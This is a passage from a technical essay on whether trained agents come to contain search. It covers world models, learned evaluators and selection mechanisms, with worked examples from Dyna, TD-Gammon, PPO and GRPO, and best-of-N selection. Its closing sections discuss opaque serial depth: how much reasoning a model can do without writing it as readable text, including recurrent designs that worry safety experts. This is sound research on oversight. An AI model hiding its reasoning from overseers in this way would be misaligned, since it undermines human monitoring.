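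*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a broader family of methods that train a reactive policy in imagined sequences of events and so need less real interaction. The policies that Freeman and colleagues trained inside their models are examples, and they show that a policy trained on imagined experience also learns the model's mistakes.

Dyna's world model is useful only with an evaluator, in this case a value learner, but Dyna doesn't need to search when it acts. An agent with learned values therefore benefits from a world model even without search, and a training process that had built both would only have to add the selection mechanism.

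### How much of the world an agent has to model

*Convergence Towards World-Models*, an essay on why trained systems develop world models, describes how a world model could gradually become useful. It considers a system made of heuristics, which are rules that recommend an action when some condition holds. At first the conditions can refer only to raw inputs. Each addition to the world model lets them refer to something new, such as a hidden object or a likely future event. Searching over actions comes later in this account, as one of several ways for a heuristic to work out what to do. If each addition to the model makes a better rule possible, the model can be useful before the system learns to search.

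The essay also claims that the system will try to learn every regularity it can, because it doesn't know in advance which ones determine its reward. The grid-world agents don't support this, since they learned to predict only some directions of movement. But they had only one task, and an agent with many goals might need to know much more.

The main result on this is a theorem in *General agents need world models*, a conference paper by Richens and colleagues. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal and responds with a definite action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent,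 meaning that its probability of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The proof needs this only for a small set of goals.

Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 when a robot pushes it. The observer offers the robot two goals, and the robot chooses one with its first action. Both goals require it to push the door ten times, returning to it after each push. One goal requires the door to open at most r times, and the other more than r times. The robot can't influence the count, so it should choose the goal that is more likely to be met.

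The probability of at most two openings is 0.38, and the probability of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most r" when r is 3 or more. An observer who sees the switch at 3 can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, a switch at 30 narrows the range to 0.296 to 0.306. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and next state.

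If P is the true probability that action a leads from s to s′, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate must improve as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. For the door, with n = 101, the bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with δ = 0.5. The actual error falls faster than the bound when δ is small and n is large. For a rare transition with a probability of 0.001, however, the same n gives a bound of about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

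The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful bound on the probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which it can do without estimating how likely that is.

The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

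Most of this information comes from the variety of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that is optimal for just one reward function. With |S| states and |A| actions, its policy contains |S| log₂|A| bits of information about the environment. That is about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions, or less than half a bit for each of the 100 state-action pairs.

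### Extensions of the theorem

Several papers in 2026 weakened the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the test goals and allows it to choose actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices if δ is below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals would reveal nothing. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomize.

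Cifuentes and Nayebi reach seemingly conflicting results about agents that see only part of their environment because they define goals differently. Cifuentes proves that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities. Nayebi says this is impossible in general, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, and he proves only that the agent needs a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures. Cifuentes defines goals by the true state of the world, even where the agent can't see it, and accepts that an agent may then reach a goal without knowing it. He adds that if the goals referred only to observations, the agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Nayebi's version seems closer to the position of a trained network, although training can reward results that the network never sees.

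Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of general competence. They prove that a suboptimal agent whose policy depends only on the current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test the agent on one transition at a time and guarantee an accurate model only of the transitions it passes. Their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about a known environment but can't be used to discover an unknown one. The idea that an agent may model only some transitions accurately also fits the grid-world agents, which could predict only some directions of movement.

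### Why a recoverable model may not be in use

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. For example, an engineer who knows the environment could compute the right action for every goal and history and store them all in an enormous table. An observer could recover the door's probability of opening from this table, even though an agent using the table would only look up actions.

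*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that in results of this kind, an observer extracts the world model by querying the agent with different inputs. The information is spread across the agent's responses to many goals, and the observer combines them. The agent computes only one of these responses in any single decision.

Cifuentes similarly argues that the agent needs to understand little. In his proof for partly hidden environments, an optimal agent can move almost entirely at random. Only its first decision matters, and that requires just enough arithmetic to work out which of the two goals is likelier.

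The theorem shows that a generally competent agent must have a world model, but not that training builds the model before the evaluator or the selection mechanism. It assumes an agent that already achieves long sequences of goals, and such an agent may have become competent by searching.

### Predictions about actions not taken

Search needs a world model that can predict the result of an action the agent hasn't taken and may never take. A video model that predicts the next frame from earlier frames can't do this if it has no input for the action.

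Having such an input isn't always enough. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes a predictor fitted to observed actions from a model of what would happen if the agent chose an action itself. Strong chess players, for example, sacrifice a queen mainly when they have seen a way to win. A network trained on their games might learn that queen sacrifices usually lead to victory, and predict a win even when a sacrifice only loses the queen. The synthetic Othello games avoid this problem because a random process chose the moves. The network trained on them could predict the legal replies to any legal move, although it has no evaluator to judge the resulting position.

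The models of Freeman and colleagues take a state and an action as inputs, as search requires. But they are reliable only where the original policy depended on them, and a search would also need predictions elsewhere. Some of them were still good enough to train a new policy from scratch, even though that policy must have tried many actions that the original would have avoided.

An observer can use the model recovered from a general agent's choices to predict the results of actions the agent didn't take. Nayebi shows that the model approximates the effects of choosing each action, provided that the environment's transition probabilities describe those effects. The observer generally can't use it to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently, but search doesn't require that, because an agent searches before it acts. However, the agent itself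 may have no way to get these predictions while it is deciding.

Dyna's world model comes closest to what search needs, because the agent already gives it a state and an action and receives a predicted next state and reward. The simplest version covers only state-action pairs the agent has tried. A neural network can generalize to new pairs, but its accuracy on them is less certain. The agent also has learned values for scoring the predicted states. To search, it would only have to query the model about several actions before its next move and compare the predictions.

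## What a learned evaluator does without lookahead

An agent can learn its values from real experience alone, without the imagined steps that Dyna's agent also uses. In temporal-difference learning, the agent acts, observes which state it reaches, and uses its value estimate for the new state to correct its estimate for the old one. This method needs neither a world model nor a selection mechanism.

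### Temporal-difference learning

When an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it updates its estimate of the state value:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

As in Dyna, α is the step size and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information.

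Suppose the robot at the junction values its current location at 0.5. It drives straight on, gets no reward, and arrives at a place it values at 0.7. If α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the junction's value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. If the robot had turned left, to the place valued at 0.2, the junction's value would have fallen to 0.47. The robot can learn before the trip ends because it uses the next place's value as an estimate of the final result. These estimates are poor at first but improve as values spread backwards from the charger, as in the Dyna example.

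A common variant, TD(λ), also passes part of each error back to earlier states. With λ = 0.7, the value of the place the robot visited just before the junction would rise by 0.014 when the junction's value rises by 0.02.

### State values, action values and the missing model

As the junction example showed, the robot needs a world model to choose a direction using V(s), but not using Q(s,a). When an action has uncertain results, its value is

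$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For example, suppose that a push opens a door with probability 0.3, that the room behind it is worth 0.9, and that staying outside is worth 0.2. Pushing is then worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The robot can learn this number by pushing the door many times and averaging what follows, without ever estimating the 0.3.

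The evaluator can therefore contain part of the world model, which weakens the claim that all three components are needed together for choices made by looking only one action ahead. But the robot can't recover that part from an action value, because a value of 0.41 would also result from a door that opens half the time onto a room worth 0.62. If someone moves the charger, the action values may all be wrong, while a separate world model would still correctly predict how often the door opens. The robot also can't chain action values together to imagine a sequence of moves, because they don't include the next state.

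Action values could make search less likely to develop. In the three-factor loss, a direct response that removed the error also removed the gradients that would have trained search. Good action values are such a response, unless situations vary too much for one learned function to cover them.

### Acting on action values

The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind introduced in 2013, learned to play Atari video games without lookahead. From recent frames of the screen, it estimated an action value for each joystick move. It played the move with the highest value without predicting anything about the next frame, apart from occasional random moves that let it discover alternatives.

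DQN used the same update rule as Dyna, with two additions to keep training stable. It trained on random samples of stored experience, and it computed its targets with an older copy of the network so that they didn't shift at every step. Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* covers many successors, including dueling networks, which estimate the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and distributional methods, which learn the whole range of likely returns instead of the average. Rainbow combined several of these improvements in one agent. Later, a transformer trained on a chess engine's action values played even chess well by picking the move with the highest score.

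Double DQN, a successor to DQN, corrects the overestimation that any selection mechanism creates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate is 0.55 on average. DQN's targets include such a maximum, so the error feeds into further estimates. Double DQN chooses the action with one network and takes its value from another, which is less likely to overestimate the same action.

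### TD-Gammon

Two decades before DQN, a backgammon program learned state values and used the rules of the game to predict the result of each move. Backgammon players roll dice to race their pieces around a board, and there are about 20 legal ways to play each roll. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) described training a network through self-play to estimate the expected outcome of a position. TD-Gammon scored the position that each legal play would produce, picked the best, and then updated its network with TD(λ). Since the rules determine those positions exactly, Tesauro didn't need to train a model of what the moves do.

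At first the network's weights were random, and games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. Tesauro found that a linear function, which gives each feature of the board a fixed value regardless of the others, can express all these early lessons. That function already played better than a typical human beginner. The network later learned judgments that depend on context, such as when a particular blocking position stops being useful. The early lessons gave it simpler steps to build on, like those that make staircase functions learnable.

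With only the raw board as input, a network trained on 200,000 games roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features, and later versions also looked further ahead. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives their results against leading human players:

| Version | Training games | Lookahead | Result |
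|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 1 ply | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 2 ply | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 2 ply | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | 3 ply | +6 points in 20 games |

A ply is one player's turn. At two ply, the program also considered the opponent's possible rolls and replies, but only for the four or five moves that looked best at one ply. The deeper search changed which moves the program played but not how it was trained.

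These results don't isolate the effect of search. Version 2.0 had both more training and deeper search than 1.0, and 20 games with dice are too few to show much about 3.0. Better evidence comes from later work by Tesauro and Galperin, also described in *Applications and Case Studies*. They had the program sample possible continuations before each move, which cut its error rate by a factor of four to six at 5 to 10 seconds a move. An evaluator trained with one-ply choices therefore also worked in a much larger search. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* that engineers have typically trained evaluators without regard to how a search will combine their scores.

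TD-Gammon's scores were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although strong play requires much finer distinctions. Tesauro explained that the candidate positions all come from the same position and are similar, so the network overestimates or underestimates them all by about the same amount. These errors cancel when the positions are compared. An evaluator can therefore help choose moves long before its values are accurate.

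Backgammon may be unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The dice force a program to encounter varied positions, and small changes to a position usually change the chance of winning only slightly. The same approach was much slower in Go, which has neither advantage. According to *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, a network without special structure needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak public-domain program.

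### Deciding when to stop or ask for help

A state's value is enough to make a decision if the value of the alternative is known. Suppose the robot can call a person who always brings it to the charger, with a penalty of 0.4. Calling is worth 0.6, so the robot should call from any place it values at less than 0.6 and otherwise continue. It doesn't need to predict where its next action leads or compare several actions. A program could use the same rule to decide when to abandon an attempt at a problem and start again.

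In backgammon, a player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must either accept or give up the game and lose the current stake. If p is the opponent's chance of winning, and there are no further doubles or bonus points, accepting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, and declining is worth −1, so the opponent should accept when p is above 1/4. Tesauro handled doubling in TD-Gammon by feeding its value estimates into an existing formula, a more elaborate version of this calculation, rather than training the program to double.

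Deciding when to stop takes more accuracy than choosing between moves. Suppose the true value of p is 0.27 but the program estimates 0.22, an error of a tenth of a point at the original stake. If every candidate move had the same error, it would cancel out when the program compared them. But when the program compares its estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.25, the error leads to the wrong decision. That may be why Sutton and Barto's chapter reports a "lopsided advantage" over top humans for the final version's moves but only a "slight edge" for its doubling.

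### Critics that never choose

An evaluator can also improve a policy without taking part in its decisions. In actor-critic training, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates state values. After each attempt, training makes the actor's choices more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it was worse. The difference between the result and the estimate is called the advantage.

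The critic helps because single results are noisy. Suppose a policy chooses left or right with equal probability, and left scores 10 while right scores 11. Without a critic, training strengthens whichever action the policy tried, in proportion to its score. If the policy has a single adjustable weight, trying right moves it 5.5 toward right, and trying left moves it 5 toward left. The average is 0.25 toward right, but the random variation is about twenty times larger. With a critic, training first subtracts the state's value, 10.5, from the score. Either action then moves the weight exactly 0.25 toward right, which keeps the same average but removes the random variation.

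Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which for years was the main method for training language models by reinforcement learning, uses a critic in this way. A language model's action is its next token and its state is all the text so far. PPO computes the temporal-difference error at each token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up the current and later errors to get the advantage:

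$$A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}$$

If one line of a proof raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8, the temporal-difference errors on that line add up to about 0.5, and training can reward that line specifically. The parameter λ controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. When λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(s).

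Critics show that an evaluator can be useful before a world model and a selection mechanism exist. They are weaker evidence that training would build an evaluator inside a policy, because engineers give the critic its own loss, and the training program, not the policy, subtracts its estimates from the returns. Engineers usually discard the critic after training. A policy is more likely to retain value information if it shares layers with the critic, because the critic's loss then shapes the features that the policy uses. For example, the network that learned to solve Sokoban puzzles has both a policy output and a value output.

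### Whether current language models have an evaluator

A PPO critic is expensive, since it is roughly as large as the policy, according to *AMIR-GRPO* (2026). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, r̄, from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, σᵣ. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO can't identify which line made the answer right or wrong. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the group provides no reward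 signal for training.

The group average serves as V at the start of an answer, since it estimates how often the model succeeds on the question. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. But the training program gets this quantity by sampling and counting, so no part of the network has to learn it.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that the open-source community has since largely abandoned critics, although newer methods such as VAPO have brought them back with strong results. This doesn't establish what companies with closed models use, but at least some strong reasoning models were trained without a value network.

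Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which does not, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Critics helped most when each update used few attempts. On tasks where a model works in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the compute. At 2,048 attempts the methods tied and GRPO used less compute, because averaging over many attempts had already removed most of the noise. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

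In a simulated pendulum task, the critic was more useful when episodes were longer. With episodes of 5 actions, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake the PPO variant that relied most on its critic. It needed 256 attempts with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200. As language models take on longer and more expensive tasks, engineers may have more reason to train critics again.

Even a good critic may be of little use for search. Wei and colleagues gave the critics they trained for language models information that the policy did not receive, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem or the hidden tests for a terminal task. This is legitimate during training, but a search in use would have no reference answer to give the critic.

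Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found another problem, which they call value flattening, in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They stopped a model at various points in its answer, had it finish many times from each, and used the fraction of correct endings to estimate the true value at that point. This fraction often changed sharply from one reasoning step to the next, while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

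Part of the explanation is that the critic's target at every token is the final reward of the same answer. For a correct answer whose true values rise from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1, those values have an average squared error of 0.27, while a flat estimate of 0.6 has an error of 0.16. Over enough answers, the true values would still give the lowest error, because some answers that reach the 0.2 stage fail. With limited data, though, the flat estimate is easier to learn. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated tokens in each answer, its error fell by 11% to 36% at the points they measured, and the resulting policies solved more problems.

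TD-Gammon's values were inaccurate, but they ranked similar positions correctly, which a search needs. The language-model critics distinguished answers that would succeed from those that would fail, but missed the differences between neighbouring steps. They might be more useful for deciding whether to abandon an answer than for choosing its next line.

A model trained by GRPO has no component designed to output values, but it may still represent something similar. For instance, researchers have found signals of answer correctness inside language models.

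### Values that assume the policy will carry on

A critic estimates the expected result if its own policy continues from the current state. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the true value of a half-finished answer is the fraction of the model's own continuations that succeed. If any mathematician could finish a partial proof but the model can't, the partial proof's value is close to 0.

A search therefore has to cover every step that the policy would not take by itself before it can rely on the critic. Suppose the left corridor at the junction, with a value of 0.2, contains a locked gate with its key hanging beside it. The charger is close behind the gate, and a robot that got through would reach it with probability 0.9, but the robot's policy never picks up keys. A one-step search rejects the corridor because 0.2 is less than 0.7. If the search also predicts the state in which the robot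 holds the key, the value is still 0.2, because the policy wouldn't use the key. The value rises to 0.9 only when the search predicts the open gate, since the policy can drive the rest of the way.

Such a critic can still support gradual improvement. If its values are exact, a policy that always takes the action with the best one-step result does at least as well as the old policy. Training can then estimate the values of the new policy and improve it again. In the example, if the robot happened to learn to open the gate when it held the key, the value of holding the key would rise, and picking it up would then look worthwhile. TD-Gammon improved in a similar way, choosing moves with its current values and learning from the games that followed.

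DQN's update is less tied to the current policy because it uses the highest action value in the next state, which is meant to estimate the value of acting as well as possible from then on. But DQN can learn that value only from actions it has tried, or from similar ones. If it has never opened a gate, it has no evidence that a key is valuable. Similarly, Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program trained by self-play may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy whose values look consistent because the program plays only against itself.

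## What a selection mechanism adds, and how much depends on the other parts

A selection mechanism proposes candidates and compares their scores. The robot at the locked gate had an evaluator, but nothing that proposed picking up the key. A selection mechanism may also loop, using the results of one round to decide what to consider in the next. Networks that don't search may still propose, compare or loop, and nearly all of them compare.

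### Comparison without search

A network that recognizes handwritten digits ends with ten scores, and the program around it outputs the digit with the highest one. This operation is called argmax. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 4, its probability rises to 0.94 and the other two fall to 0.05 and 0.02, although their scores haven't changed. Transformers also use softmax in their attention heads to weight each earlier position in the text, so they compare scores in every layer.

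Another way to compare is mutual inhibition, in which each unit of a network suppresses the others. Suppose two units start at 0.6 and 0.5, and at every step each unit's activity drops by half of the other's, but not below zero. After three steps the weaker unit is at 0 and the stronger at about 0.24, so a small initial difference has left only one unit active.

None of these networks searches, because their scores don't depend on what each option would lead to. But they have already learned to compare those scores for another purpose, and a network that began to predict and score the results of its actions could reuse that comparison.

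### Majority voting

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. Majority voting returns the most common one. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote among five independent answers is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time.

Each answer's score is the number of votes it gets, which estimates how likely the model is to give that answer, so there is no separate evaluator. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common. If the model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, taking the majority of five answers lowers its accuracy to 32%. The program must also be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

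An evaluator can find correct answers that voting would reject. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 50 and makes the same mistake in half of the others. With 100 attempts, a vote will almost certainly choose the mistake, but there is an 87% chance that at least one attempt is correct, and a perfect evaluator would recognize it. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), a paper on reusing a trained model's layers, cites evidence that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt often grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

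A selection mechanism can be useful without an evaluator, as in majority voting, at least when an ordinary program does the selecting.

### The gain from choosing the best of N

How much selection adds depends on the number of candidates, how much they differ and how accurate their scores are. Suppose a candidate's true worth W has an average of μ and a standard deviation, or spread, of σ. Rescale the scores so that they have an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and let ρ be their correlation with true worth. If worth and score are jointly normally distributed, the expected worth of a candidate with score z is

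$$E[W \mid z] = \mu + \rho\sigma z$$

A random pick is worth μ on average. Selection instead takes the highest of N independent scores. Write m_N for the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over a random pick is then

$$G = \rho\,\sigma\,m_N$$

The maximum m_N is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, which gives these gains in units of σ:

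| Candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.77 |

For example, a robot might score possible routes whose travel times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the time each route actually saves, choosing the highest-scoring of four routes saves about 5 minutes, and choosing the highest-scoring of sixteen saves about 9.

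The gain is zero if the scores are unrelated to true worth, if all the candidates are equally good, or if there is only one candidate. At these extremes the joint-requirement claim is correct. But even a correlation of 0.1 saves the robot about a minute with four routes, and every further improvement in ρ helps in proportion. In the three-factor loss, training stalled when two parts were both at zero. A network that already compares several different options has σ and m_N above zero, so a slightly better evaluator is useful immediately. (Gradient descent can detect this through a gradual comparison such as softmax, but not through a strict argmax, whose output doesn't change when a score moves slightly.)

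Adding candidates has diminishing returns, since m_N is only 3.24 even with a thousand candidates. When ρ is 0.5, a system needs about 30 candidates to do as well as it would with four candidates and perfect scoring. The formula assumes normal distributions, and it can overestimate the benefit of selection if the evaluator sometimes makes very large errors, because selection favours candidates that the evaluator overrates.

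### How errors in the world model reduce the gain

In search, the score is the evaluator's judgment of a predicted state, so errors in either part lower ρ. If the score equals true worth plus two independent errors, with spread τ_V from the evaluator and τ_M from the world model, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau_V^2 + \tau_M^2}}$$

When σ and τ_V are both 1, a perfect world model gives a ρ of 0.71. A world-model error of 1 lowers ρ to 0.58, and an error of 3 lowers it to 0.30. Even the model with an error of 3 keeps more than 40% of the gain from a perfect model.

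Each step of prediction usually adds error, so looking further ahead is worthwhile only if the evaluator judges later states more accurately, by enough to offset that error. Errors that affect every candidate equally don't change which one is selected, as TD-Gammon's inaccurate but consistent scores showed. But if the world model ignores the action, every candidate gets the same score.

### Search that rarely lists whole plans

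*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes search that starts with the most restrictive constraints. Someone with a nearly full calendar who is planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a free hour first, because the calendar rules out most plans. They then choose a shop near wherever they will be, which can wait because there are shops everywhere. Many people instead imagine search as "babble and prune", which means producing complete candidates and discarding the bad ones. johnswentworth objected to this picture a few months before NicholasKees and janus did.

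The gain formula shows why this is more efficient. If a plan consists of ten independent decisions, each with a spread of 1, whole plans have a spread of √10, or about 3.16. With perfect scores, choosing the best of 40 randomly generated plans gains about 6.8. Choosing the best of four options for each decision also requires 40 scores but gains 10.3. Matching that gain by comparing only whole plans would require more than a thousand of them. Real decisions interact, so the advantage is usually smaller, and much of the skill is in finding subproblems that interact little.

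A searcher also needs to know which subproblems to work on. johnswentworth describes a general way to choose them, called problem relaxation, which solves an easier version of the problem by ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and its length is a rough estimate of the distance still to go. The search algorithm A\* adds this estimate to the distance already travelled and extends the partial route with the lowest total. If one route has covered 60 metres and ends 30 metres from the exit, and another has covered 40 and ends 80 metres away, A\* extends the first, because 90 is less than 120.

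Relaxation makes the three parts less independent than the joint-requirement claim assumes. The evaluator in this example is a simplified world model, a maze without walls, so a system that can ignore parts of its world model may not need to learn a separate evaluator. Such estimates also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most journeys, wherever they end, so a network could learn it while doing many tasks.

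A\* still has a selection mechanism, but most of its candidates are partial routes. Leon Lang, a reader of the essay, objected that finding something that satisfies a constraint usually also involves going through a list. johnswentworth agreed that going through a list works for small subproblems, but said most of the work is in reducing a large problem to small ones. Oliver Sourbut, another reader, wanted to reserve the word "search" for processes that evaluate their proposals. A formula that produces the answer directly would then count only as a proposal. He added that a skilled problem-solver may need just one proposal and a judgment that it is good enough. In that case N in the gain formula is 1, so selection adds nothing and all the benefit comes from a higher μ, the average quality of the system's proposals.

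Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent doesn't favour internal search, replied that problem relaxation was a strong reason to expect something like A\*. He still rejected johnswentworth's claim that training favours search because it is compact. He also thought that search's ability to call itself on subproblems would favour it only in recurrent networks, which can reuse their weights, and not in ordinary transformers.

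### How much looping fits into one pass

A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it could score many candidates at once if it represented them at different positions. But it can't repeat a layer within a pass, so each round of a search needs its own copy of the evaluator. If predicting and scoring a state takes ten layers, a 100-layer network can run at most ten rounds in sequence.

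Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit by breaking a network's computation into elementary operations and counting the longest sequence in which each must wait for the one before. Adding up n numbers, for instance, takes about log₂ n rounds, because a machine can add many pairs at the same time. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and estimate the depth of a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of T tokens as

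$$D \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17\right)$$

With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 8,600 operations. Doubling the text length adds only 100 operations, while doubling the layers adds 8,600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of low depth can't solve planning problems in general.

Some planning problems need little depth because a simple rule can replace search. Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, study networks that work backwards from a goal. To clear a block that has others stacked on it, for example, a robot has to remove the top one first, so it has no alternatives to compare. Mao and colleagues found no such rule for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and think no fixed-size network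 is likely to solve it in general.

Even without alternatives to compare, a task can require more steps than a network has layers. Mao and colleagues trained networks to route trucks between fewer than ten cities. A three-layer network succeeded on every test with ten cities but on only 23% of those with 50. A network that applied more layers to larger maps succeeded on all of them.

Training may teach a model to plan far fewer steps ahead than its layers allow. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a graph with several equally long branches and asked which branch led to a given endpoint. The models had to answer in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Each training run used branches of one length and rewarded only the final answer. A small transformer learned to plan three steps ahead, and adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of much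 larger models reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples.

Large models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But models trained on five steps could solve problems of up to eight, so they had enough layers for a method that direct training hadn't found. Other researchers had trained small transformers to plan at least 15 steps ahead by mixing easy and hard problems. These results resemble those for the staircase functions, where the easier terms made the harder ones learnable. They support the joint-requirement claim in one respect, because training often failed when several steps had to work together before any of them was rewarded. But they don't show how well training can build a comparison of candidates, because the small transformer seemed to trace the path back from the endpoint instead.

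### Loops through text and through reused layers

After only 20 training updates, a model that Xu and colleagues trained to write out this backward path solved graphs that required 20 steps. A model that writes reuses its weights for every token, so it can learn an evaluator once and apply it to any number of candidates in turn. The intermediate results must pass through text, which people can read, so by Sheffield and colleagues' measure the hidden depth is still that of a single pass.

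Looped transformers reuse layers before producing a token. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) gives the general form as

$$h^{(r)} = f_\theta\left(h^{(r-1)}\right), \qquad r = 1, \dots, R$$

where h is the network's internal state and f is a block of L layers with weights θ. After R loops the state has passed through R × L layers, but the network has learned only L. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies the task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. The range over which its network can detect a connection grows as 3 to the power of the number of loops, so four loops cover 81 links.

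Companies may already be using such loops. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a recurrent design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. That would allow a few more rounds of evaluation between tokens, but not a long search.

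More loops take more time and don't always improve the answer. According to *There Is No Free Loop*, large looped models benefit from extra loops within the range of depths used in training. When the graph network in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* ran beyond its training range, it solved harder problems at first but eventually began to fail.

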